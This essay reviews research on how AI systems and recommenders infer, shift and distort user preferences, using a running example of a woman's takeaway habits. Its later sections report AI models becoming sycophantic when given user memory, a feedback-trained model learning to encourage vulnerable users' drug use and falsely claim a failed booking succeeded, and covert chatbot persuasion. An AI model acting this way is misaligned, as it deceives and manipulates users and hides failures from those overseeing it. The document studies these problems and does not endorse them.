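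### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept most of this analysis but think that the veto makes alignment trivial. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, so they want to set limits on it. (They say inaction always passes because it leaves preferences unchanged. That isn't quite right, since people also change without the system's help.)

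The case starts from the idea that preferences come in layers. Maya wants noodles tonight, but she also has a practical goal of spending less, thinks of herself as someone learning to cook, and values her health and her friends. These layers change at different speeds and can conflict. Preferences also form partly through interaction. After choosing between two options, people often value the chosen one more, especially if they had no strong preference before. They also like a medical treatment better when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. On this view, asking Maya every morning whether she regrets her takeaway also influences her, and may teach her to regret it more often.

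Their model therefore tracks the person's beliefs $b_t$ as well as their preferences $\theta_t$ and the state of the world $x_t$:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

The system's action is $a_t$, and $m_t$ is how the product presents options and asks for input. Designers and institutions control $m_t$. Separating it from $a_t$ helps show whether Maya changed because of what an algorithm learned or because someone put a large "order again" button on the first screen.

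The system tries to improve its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

- Inner coherence limits how much conflict between the layers builds up over time.
- Reflective endorsement requires the person at the end of the period to be reasonably satisfied with what happened.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the system shifts preferences away from a baseline.
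- Epistemic integrity forbids it to increase, on average, the factual errors that the person's preferences depend on.
- Empowerment under uncertainty tells it to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

Kanwal and Tran call these meta-preferences and credit the idea to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022). In that paper, meta-preferences are an individual's own, such as wanting to lose a prejudice or become a particular sort of person. Kanwal and Tran instead apply the same constraints to everyone, and designers set how strict they are. Maya might welcome an app that changed her tastes a great deal, while another user might want no influence at all, so no single budget would suit both.

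Bounded influence shows how much work remains. It measures the gap $\Delta_t$ between the person's expected preferences with the system and under a baseline policy, and requires

$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t.$$

Suppose that Maya's liking for cooking would stay at 40 out of 100 without the app, and that $B = 30$ and $\delta_{\max} = 5$. An app that raises it by 2 points a week produces gaps of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and breaks the second limit in the third week. An app that raises it by 5 points overnight and holds it there stays within both limits for the same four weeks. Kanwal and Tran introduce the second limit as a cap on the speed of change, but their formula caps the size of the gap, so it rules out the gradual change here and allows the sudden one. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each week's gap with the previous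 week's. The sum also counts a lasting change again every week, so the 5-point change would exceed the budget by the seventh week even if the app had done nothing since.

These faults look repairable, but choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest using minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. They concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where the person's existing path is harmful, as with addiction. If a woman is addicted to sports betting, a tight limit on the AI's influence would also limit how much it could help her quit.

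The paper presents the framework as a starting point and does not test it on users. It leaves open how to measure almost every quantity in the framework, and a real system would have to infer a person's preferences and beliefs from what they do and say. The paper also suggests that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, which seems sensible. An app that talks to Maya every evening for years would have to meet many requirements, while a calculator would not have to meet any.

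### Whether endorsement at the end can be trusted

Reflective endorsement is the constraint closest to ordinary ideas of serving someone well. It requires

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\tau$ is everything that happened, $\theta_T$ is the person's preferences at the end, and $D_{\text{refl}}$ is high if the person would by then prefer some readily available alternative. Final reward uses the same judge, and Carroll and colleagues found that it gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people.

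In Bob's three-step example, he is content at the end if the system leaves him alone. If it shows him conspiracy theories throughout, he ends as a conspiracy theorist and is also content. If it shows them for two steps and then leaves him alone, he recovers and objects to what happened. With a strict enough tolerance, the constraint rejects only this last history, so it permits manipulation that lasts.

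Kanwal and Tran can partly reply that a constraint only rules policies out, so it doesn't reward a system for producing approval as final reward does. But the system also optimizes its estimate of well-being, which they define to include satisfied preferences. It can raise that part of the estimate by changing the preferences.

The other constraints offer a better reply. Conspiracy theories lead Bob to make more factual errors, so the epistemic integrity constraint would rule them out even though he approves at the end. But Bob is an easy case because his new preferences depend on falsehoods.

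A harder case is the app mentioned earlier that feeds Maya articles about the joys of never cooking. Suppose the articles are accurate, and after a year she no longer wants to cook. Her factual beliefs are no less accurate than before, so the app satisfies epistemic integrity. She endorses the year. Her layers of preference also agree better than before, because she has lost the wish that conflicted with her takeaways. Kanwal and Tran want conflicts settled in favor of deeper commitments, but the measures of disagreement they suggest are just as low when the deeper commitment is the one she drops. Empowerment applies mainly when the system is uncertain about what she wants, and by now it has little uncertainty left. Only bounded influence could still restrain the app, and that depends on numbers the designers choose. If the app's developer earns a commission on deliveries, it has a reason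 to set permissive limits.

One could also require approval from Maya as she was at the start. This would protect her from the articles, but it would let her earlier self veto changes she might later be right to welcome, which is how lock-in begins. Kanwal and Tran mention the option of asking at several points along the way, but this would catch sudden changes better than slow ones.

A more promising approach is to ask how the change happened. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preferences about which preferences to have from preferences about how they form. Someone may be happy to end up liking jazz but object to a company using subliminal messages to bring this about. They cite the view that such methods are wrong because people cannot understand why they have the preferences that result, whereas learning and deliberate self-improvement are acceptable. This would explain the different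 reactions to Bob and Diana. It applies less clearly to Maya's articles, which she consciously read and could have ignored, although she probably didn't know that the app had selected them to change her mind. If the app had told her this at the start, she could have refused.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that a system should follow legitimate changes and may ignore others, and that telling them apart requires understanding what caused them. A developer can give people's later decisions more weight if they reflect more careful thought, but should use a method that tolerates noise if people's answers merely fluctuate.

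Under this approach, how the assistant should respond to the woman who wants fast food depends on what led to her request. If her doctor has told her that her health has improved and she has thought it over, the new request should replace the old one. If it is eleven at night after a terrible day, this may be the kind of request she asked the assistant to refuse, and it could remind her of that and offer to drop the rule tomorrow if she still wants to. If the assistant has been sending her soothing messages for weeks, it could show her those messages from its logs, beside her original instruction, before she decides. The logs could not fully establish whether the messages changed her mind, since her friends may have been telling her the same thing.

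## Can considered intent be told apart from habit in the data?

Judging whether an app has changed Maya's mind requires some idea of what she wanted before, but the app has only her orders. Those orders can't distinguish her from the woman who made the same 100 choices and enjoyed every takeaway. A richer record can sometimes tell them apart, but only with an assumption about which of Maya's actions or words to trust.

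### One record, many possible wishes

Suppose Maya wants takeaway on a fraction $w$ of evenings, and orders it. On the other evenings she wants to cook, but tiredness defeats her with probability $t$. Her chance of ordering is then

$$w + (1-w)t = 0.7.$$

One equation can't settle two unknowns, so very different Mayas fit the same 70 orders.

| $w$ | $t$ | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | She orders only when she wants takeaway |
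| 0.2 | 0.625 | She wants to cook on 80 evenings and is too tired on 50 of them |
| 0 | 0.7 | She always wants to cook and is too tired on 70 evenings |

Her morning reviews support the middle row, but the app doesn't have them. It could add her sleep data and find that she orders after short nights. This would improve its predictions but wouldn't show which row is right. Tiredness may stop her from doing what she wants, or it may reasonably change what she wants, since few people want to chop onions after five hours' sleep.

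Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the rewards into behavior and contains all the person's biases. They show that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. This is true because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behavior. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since the theorem holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

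Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and three absurdly simple ones ranked near the top. In Maya's case, these would be that she wants exactly what she does and is perfectly rational, that she wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, or that she wants the opposite of everything she does and is perfectly bad at getting it. Each needs only a description of her behavior and a little extra code. They argue informally, without proof, that a sensible explanation is probably longer because it must also specify which evenings were mistakes and how bad they were. Simplicity also can't distinguish any explanation from one that reverses both the person's wishes and their way of pursuing them.

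Any system that treats choices as preferences assumes that Maya is perfectly rational. This is more dangerous than assuming that she hates everything she chooses, because nobody will build an app on that second assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a developer needs normative assumptions to rule out perfect rationality. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and people understand one another because they share many of them. One that would help here is that Maya is usually right when she says she regrets a meal. A developer can use her reviews to select the middle row only with this assumption, because otherwise the reviews are just more behavior.

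### Data that would separate the explanations

Granted some such assumption, several kinds of data would tell a liking for takeaway from a wish to cook that tiredness defeats.

| Extra data | If she likes takeaway ($w = 0.7$) | If tiredness defeats her ($w = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews the next morning | Few regrets | About 50 regrets in 70 takeaways |
| Dinner chosen at breakfast | Takeaway on about 70 days in 100 | Takeaway on about 20 |
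| An offer to hide the app on weeknights | She declines | She may well accept |

Saved recipes and abandoned orders are weaker evidence of the same sort. Vegetables going off in the fridge might show that Maya wanted to cook, or only that she felt optimistic about cooking when she bought them.

A system that aims only to predict consumption can destroy evidence of considered intent. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine someone who can't stop eating Doritos and therefore buys only a few small bags. Those small bags are the best clue to what the person wants. But a smart pantry that tracks what gets eaten treats them as a sign of unmet demand and orders more, so large bags gradually replace the small ones.

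The same paper compares behavioral data to sonar. Inferring a preference from a choice requires some psychology, just as converting an echo's return time into a distance requires physics. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift, but developers who train models on radiologists' readings typically don't record how long the doctor had been working. Sleep data would be useful here after all, because if a developer is willing to assume that tiredness makes Maya's choices worse, the data show which ones to discount.

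### An impulsive and a deliberate self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, analyze what happens when a person's impulses and considered intent both shape the same behavioral record. In their example, a party guest empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that the host will take it away.

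In the mathematical model, a user scrolls through posts. After each one, the impulsive self wants another with probability $p$, and the user then carries on without thinking. The paper calls $p$ moreishness. The deliberate self stays interested after each post with probability $q$, and while it is interested a post is worth $\bar v$ to it on average. Every post also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Once the deliberate self loses interest it wants to leave, but it can't until the impulsive self lets go. The expected number of posts $T$ and the expected net benefit $S$ to the deliberate self are

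$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

In each formula, one term covers the posts the user wanted and the other covers the posts that followed. If $E[S]$ would be negative, the user stays away. The table uses $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| Feed | $p$ | $q$ | Posts per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
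| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.889 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length can't tell the two nine-post feeds apart, although one benefits the user nine times as much. If it kept making the original feed more moreish, sessions would lengthen to 10 posts and the benefit would fall to zero. The user would then leave the platform, with no earlier sign of trouble in the session lengths. This would happen even though the platform in this model aims only to make its users happy. A user-controlled browser plug-in that ranked posts by engagement would make the same mistake, as would a personal model that its user owned and trained on their own clicks.

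More use can come with more benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the most beneficial, it must either be more moreish than the most beneficial content or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, as a long series of instructional videos might when one short video would have been enough. If nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has roughly the same value, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing benefit. Moreish content can also be better, and then making the feed more moreish helps the user up to a point and harms them beyond it.

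A few surveys could show a platform which situation it is in. Beyond some session length, average satisfaction rises with length if $q > p$ and falls if $p > q$. The platform could also ask people how long they meant to stay. A user of the "harder to put down" feed wanted five posts and read nine, and the four extra posts imply that $p = 0.8$. Maya's 50 regretted orders are a similar excess. But a platform shouldn't simply minimize this excess, because it would also be zero if nobody used the platform.

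The model gets definite answers by assuming that the deliberate self's preferences are the person's actual ones, so any pleasure Maya takes in her noodles counts only if her deliberate self values it. The paper states this assumption openly, and it is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann call for.

### What audits of real feeds have found

The best direct comparison of engagement with stated preference comes from Twitter. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). For each user, they collected the first 10 tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the 10 most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

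People rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the site. So the gap between what holds people's attention and what they say they want was small on average and mostly found in political tweets, where the ranking favored angry ones.

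A later study found a larger conflict by asking about people's values instead of individual posts. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They compared the users' stated values, such as caring and tradition, with the values that posts expressed. On a scale from −1 to 1, posts from the accounts people followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with their values, while the values that the ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15.

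Likes and reposts fitted people's values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies hardly did, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, presumably because people reply to posts that annoy them. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and the ranking then shows them more. They haven't tested that explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. Still, it is plausible that a personal model should not treat an hour spent arguing with a message as a request for more like it.

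### Quick choices and slow ones

If impulsive behavior is the problem, a developer could train on choices that people made slowly. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Automating Automaticity*. Participants chose movies recommended by strangers, and the researchers randomly gave the strangers names that suggested they did or didn't belong to the participant's own group. People favored recommendations from their group, especially when the researchers rushed them. A recommender trained on the rushed choices was more biased than one trained on the unhurried ones.

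The researchers then examined two Facebook systems. News Feed learned largely from scrolling and reacting, which people do almost automatically, while People You May Know learned from decisions about whom to befriend. In the United States, News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than the user's stated interest in them would justify. Posts from the user's own group in the bottom quarter of stated interest ranked nearly as high as posts from other groups in the next quarter up. The researchers found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims in India, but they detected no such bias in People You May Know in either country. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the movie experiment is better evidence that haste was the cause.

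Maya's app could apply this by giving more weight to an order she planned on Sunday than to one she reordered in twenty seconds on Tuesday. Slowness is an imperfect sign of thought, though. She might browse for ten minutes on Tuesday because she is too tired to decide.

Deliberate choices can also contain the biases one hoped to remove. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference, the selection became less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People apparently did want to hear less from their opponents.

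### When stated interests and reading differ

How well people's reading matches their stated interests depends heavily on how agreement is measured. In an audit of a news app, *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) used six months of logs from 698 people who had told the app which categories of news interested them. For 77% of them, the category they read most was among their stated interests. When Park replaced each user's list with another user's, the figure was still 62%, because people list several interests and a few categories are popular with everyone.

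Park also compared each person's stated interests with their three most-read categories, dividing the number of categories in both sets by the number in either. Someone who listed five interests, one of which was in their top three, would score 1/7, or 0.14. If two were in their top three, they would score 2/6, or 0.33. The average was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for the shuffled lists. So stated interests explain some of what people read, but not most of it.

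Bad habits don't explain the whole gap. Some users had clicked on very few articles, and among those with at least five clicks the average rose to 0.30. About 65% of clicks came through headline sections, so what people read also depended on what the app displayed prominently. Someone who lists science and culture may still read about an election when one is happening. Park advises platforms against measuring preference by clicks alone, which seems right, but the stated list alone would also be a poor measure.

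### Methods that look for deeper preferences

Researchers who personalize language models know that much of a user's text says little about the user. In *NextQuill* (Zhao, You and colleagues, 2025), the remedy is to separate what a person's history contributes from what anyone would have written. For each word piece $y_t$ that the user wrote in response to a prompt $x$, a model that has seen the training data estimates its probability with and without the user's history $h$:

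$$\text{effect}_t = P(y_t \mid x, h, y_{<t}) - P(y_t \mid x, \varnothing, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. If the effect exceeds a threshold, training gives that word piece extra weight. Another training term pushes the difference between the model's predictions with and without the history toward what the user wrote.

Suppose Maya writes "noodles again tonight". The model might give "noodles" a probability of 5% without her history and 60% with it, for an effect of 0.55, while "tonight" might only go from 30% to 31%. The method would concentrate on "noodles", which is sensible if the aim is to write like her. But the habit she most regrets is also one of her most distinctive, so the method would count it as a strong preference. In the paper's term "causal preference effect", "causal" refers to her history's influence on the prediction, so the measure doesn't distinguish a choice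 caused by a craving from one caused by a judgment. The training target is whatever the user wrote, which includes considered judgments only where she wrote them down.

*Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly targets goals that users leave unstated. In one example, a user is uncomfortable sharing their real-time location but wants to keep their family updated. A model that takes this literally might suggest a service that sends a location pin whenever the user arrives somewhere. This avoids real-time sharing but creates a log of the user's movements, which someone who cares about privacy would probably dislike even more.

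To teach this sort of reasoning, the researchers built 3,000 examples, each pairing a stated preference with a question. A language model simulated a council of experts that reasoned through each example, and another model criticized and scored every step. The researchers trained a reward model to reproduce the criticisms and scores, then used it to train the assistant.

Unlike NextQuill's, this training target includes judgment about what a person would want on reflection, but that judgment comes from models and not from any user. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the simulated council supplies the normative assumptions. If Maya said she wanted to cook more, the assistant might infer that she cared about her health when she was trying to save money, and nothing in the training would correct the mistake. Such a method seems most useful for thinking of questions. The assistant could ask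 the user whether a log of arrivals would bother them too, so that the judgment would come from the user.

### Whether statements are any more reliable

If the question is whether Maya's behavior departs from what she wants, we can't dismiss her statement for failing to predict her behavior. Economists have long trusted choices over statements, partly because people often fail to do what they say they will, but that is a weak reason to do so here.

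More serious objections are that people may say what they think a researcher wants to hear, or tire of answering. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values shift with details as trivial as the order of the questions. Agan and colleagues considered whether participants had exaggerated their interest in friends of another race. They reply that the participants didn't know the study was about discrimination, and that exaggeration should have made People You May Know look biased too. This is a reasonable defense of their study, but it doesn't show that people's statements are reliable in general.

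Random errors have little effect on the result. Suppose Maya gives the wrong answer about one takeaway in ten, whether or not she regretted it. If she regretted none of her 70 takeaways, she would still report about seven regrets. She reports 50, far more than carelessness alone could plausibly produce, which would mean that she truly regrets about 54.

Systematic errors are harder to deal with. Maya may report regret because she thinks people ought to cook, and collecting more reviews would not correct for that. The identification problem therefore applies to her statements as well as her orders, since both fit more than one combination of wishes and biases. It helps to combine sources that go wrong for different reasons. Tiredness distorts her orders at seven in the evening but probably not a choice she makes at breakfast, and a wish to sound virtuous has less effect when the choice has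 consequences. The app could offer each morning to block takeaway orders until midnight. If she regularly accepted, that would support what she says in her reviews. If she kept declining while reporting regret, the app should give the regret less weight or ask her why.

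## Does a fitted model change what its user wants?

Reviews and blocked orders might show that Maya regrets 50 of her 70 takeaways. Suppose a year later she still orders 70 but regrets only 10. She may have changed for reasons unrelated to the app, such as a better noodle shop opening nearby, or the app may have changed her, for instance by praising every order. Either way, if the app still relies on last year's reviews, its model of her is out of date.

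Engineers tend to call all of this "drift", but it takes different data to detect each kind.

| What happened | Data that would show it |
|---|---|
| Maya changed on her own | Her dated records and repeated answers, compared with those of similar people who don't use the app |
| The app's picture of her went stale | The app's old predictions, checked against what she does and says now |
| The app changed her (induced preference change) | A random split of users between this app and a plainer one, with the same questions before and after |

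A company can check for staleness with data it already has, but finding the cause of a change is harder. Suppose regretted takeaways fall from 50 to 30 among users of the personalized app, and from 50 to 35 among users whom the company randomly gave a plain list of restaurants. Personalization then accounts for 5 of the drop of 20. Because this is an average, the company can't tell from it whether the app changed Maya.

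### Change in people's records

*SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) measured how much people's writing changes over time, using paper abstracts by 100 researchers and reviews by 100 Amazon customers. The study put each person's writing in date order, divided it into five periods and compared the first period with later ones, using random variation within the same person's writing as a baseline.

Between the first and last periods, the customers' star ratings shifted 2.7 times as much as the baseline, and the sentiment of their reviews shifted 2.2 times as much. Between the first two periods, sentiment had shifted barely more than the baseline. So people's records change, and the change grows with time. But Kim and Kim don't assume that every difference is a change in preference. A customer who has a baby may start reviewing prams instead of headphones and still be just as hard to please. Amazon's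 own recommendations also influenced what these customers bought, so we can't tell from the records how much they changed on their own.

To keep a user's adapter current, SPRInG trains it only on the 30% of new texts with the highest drift score. With the researchers' settings, the score is

$$S = -\log\frac{p_{\text{adapter}}}{p_{\text{base}}} + \log p_{\text{base}},$$

where each $p$ is the typical probability that a model gives to a word piece the user wrote. The first term is high when the user's adapter predicts a text worse than the shared model does, which suggests that it hasn't yet learned something about the user. The second term lowers the score of text that even the shared model finds unlikely, since this may be gibberish. Here is how it might rank three of Maya's messages.

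| Subject | $p_{\text{base}}$ | $p_{\text{adapter}}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking pasta, which is new for her | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.9 |
| Noodles again | 0.20 | 0.50 | −2.5 |
| Fermenting her own soy sauce, also new | 0.02 | 0.01 | −3.2 |

The adapter would learn about the pasta first and the soy sauce last, although both are equally new to it. A method like this tracks a user's changes best when the user is becoming more like other people.

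Selective training helped with the abstracts. Adapters trained on the selected texts scored 0.324 on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap with what the person actually wrote, compared with 0.312 for adapters trained on a random 30% of the texts and 0.300 for those trained on all of them. With reviews, the three scores were almost the same. Updating can also make adapters worse. When adapters were trained repeatedly on a growing history of abstracts, their score fell from 0.319 after the first update to 0.282 after the last, by which time a model with no personalization scored 0.298. The main comparison doesn't include an adapter frozen after the first period, so it measures how well different ways of updating work, but not how quickly a fitted model becomes outdated.

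### What memory does to a model's answers

An app could change Maya by agreeing with her too readily. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Several research groups have measured whether it increases when a model has more information about its user.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks, making about 90 requests each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from online posts whose writers had been judged by other readers to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table gives the rate of sycophantic answers when the model had no information about the user, and the change in percentage points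 when it had the student's conversations or a memory profile written from them.

| Model | No information | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The short profile had more effect than the conversations it summarizes, perhaps because it came with an instruction to personalize. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information. Two models also became more agreeable after long conversations unrelated to the student, Llama by 15 points and Gemini by 9. On political topics, where the researchers tested only two models, explanations moved toward the student's views only if the model could infer those views.

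A memory system can also preserve a user's mistakes. In *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user expresses a misconception in conversation, and a model later gets a question with a wrong answer that matches the misconception. The researchers counted how often models switched to that wrong answer after answering correctly without any history. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the whole conversation in its input, and between 18% and 41% of the time with three commercial memory systems. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to about 3%.

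Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the step that condenses a conversation into short entries, because it tends to keep the user's claims and lose the corrections. Suppose Maya tells her app that noodles are worse for her than pasta, and the app explains that they aren't. If the stored entry reads "believes noodles are less healthy than pasta", the correction is lost. With one of the systems, whether the assistant had challenged the user made almost no difference, but if the user had accepted the correction, that system's rate on moral questions fell from 42% to 7%. Memory helped when the user was right. In those cases, models that had answered a moral question wrongly switched to the correct answer at least 72% of the time.

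Users' past remarks can also distort a model's answers to factual questions. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a mistaken remark from the user's past before such questions, and the share of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers that followed the mistake rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. The benchmark also tests whether models distinguish memories that should affect an answer from those that shouldn't. For example, a user's fondness for one laptop shouldn't affect a judgment about which laptop has better specifications, but their current tastes should shape a recommendation.

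*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) counts irrelevant personal references and repetition as well as sycophancy. Adding memory lowered models' scores by 26% to 61%, and simple retrieval lowered them less than more elaborate systems did. About half the questions test repetition, so these figures are not rates of sycophancy. Repetition could still matter to Maya, because an app that brings every question about dinner back to noodles narrows what she considers, even if it never flatters her.

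Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) found smaller effects in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They counted only unwarranted agreement, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. They tested 14 models on about 3,300 messages from simulated users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the message, the increase was only 2.4 points.

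The same study casts some doubt on the common explanation that human raters teach models to flatter. In three large collections of ratings, people preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often when agreement was appropriate.

The estimates probably differ because the tests presented the user's claim in different ways. In the Meta study, the claim was in the user's message with or without a profile, so the profile could only add to the pressure to agree that was already there. In Bensal and colleagues' test, the claim came from the memory. The risk therefore seems to depend less on whether an app has a memory than on what the app stores and how its developers tell the model to use it.

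### Training on the user's approval

Training a model on its users' reactions rewards it for influencing them, as Carroll and colleagues showed with Bob. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, this way in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Other language models played the users and gave its answers a thumbs up or down.

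In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs, and only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. The trained model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. The researchers had described the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when they left those traits out of the descriptions. The model scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.

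The remedies the researchers tried were unreliable. Mixing in safety examples helped little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. In another setting, a booking tool failed and the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking. When the researchers used a second model to filter such conversations out of the training data, the chatbot learned to talk users out of traveling instead.

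This shows what training would teach a model if such users existed, but not how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with private adapters, which seems plausible because an adapter trained on one person's reactions doesn't have to distinguish susceptible users from others. If Maya gives a thumbs up whenever the app tells her she has earned her noodles, her adapter will learn to tell her so. But one person supplies few reactions, so the adapter would have much less to learn from.

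### How suggestions could change a taste

All of these experiments measure what a model does. None tracked whether people wanted something different afterwards, and users can ignore a model's flattery.

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways in which recommendations might change a person's tastes. The simplest is mere exposure, in which people come to like what they see often. If $\pi_t$ is the person's current taste and $v_t$ is the item shown, then

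$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma(v_t - \pi_t),$$

so each showing moves the taste a fraction $\gamma$ of the way toward the item. Suppose Maya's liking for noodles is 40 out of 100, a noodle suggestion counts as 100, and $\gamma$ is 0.05. Ten suggestions would raise her liking to 64.

Operant conditioning depends on surprise, so she will want the noodles more if they are better than she expected and less if they are worse. Hedonic adaptation returns her enjoyment to its usual level after a while, whatever the app suggests.

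Laboratory evidence supports both mere exposure and hedonic adaptation. In one experiment, each extra viewing of pictures of invented products raised their attractiveness ratings by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, people's liking for a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the tenth second and the end of the first minute. Curmei and colleagues don't claim that their equations will fit data from real recommender systems. The experiments make it believable that suggestions could change what a user wants, but we can't predict from them whether a year of noodle suggestions would make Maya fonder of noodles or bored with them.

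### Experiments on people

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the best test of slow, hidden influence, a field experiment titled *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, gave American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

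Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the gap. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to prompt such conversations. But among people who got at least one covert argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The covert arguments were brief remarks in conversations about something else. The timing also favored the open conversation, since people gave their opinions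 immediately after it, whereas a covert remark might have been weeks old by then.

In a separate test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favorable view and others a balanced one. The favorable version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. People in the covert persuasion group were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

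A dinner app would not have to wait for a chance to make a suggestion. It could make 56 in eight weeks, while people in the covert group had an average of two or three conversations that mentioned basic income. Maya also expects suggestions from the app, so they wouldn't make her suspicious. So the study is less reassuring about personal models than about political chatbots.

But Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against its users, while a fitted model mostly goes along with them. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI either to strengthen or to weaken people's political views in personalized conversations. The AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that it could make them more confident. This is mildly reassuring about a model that only agrees with its user, although people who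 already hold a firm view may have little room to become surer of it.

People have worried about this for longer with recommender systems, especially that they trap users in "filter bubbles" of agreeable content. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube. More partisan recommendations substantially changed what people watched but had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. An app's personal model could likewise change what Maya orders without changing what she wants. But the experiments were short. According to the University of Pennsylvania, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before answering questions about their views.

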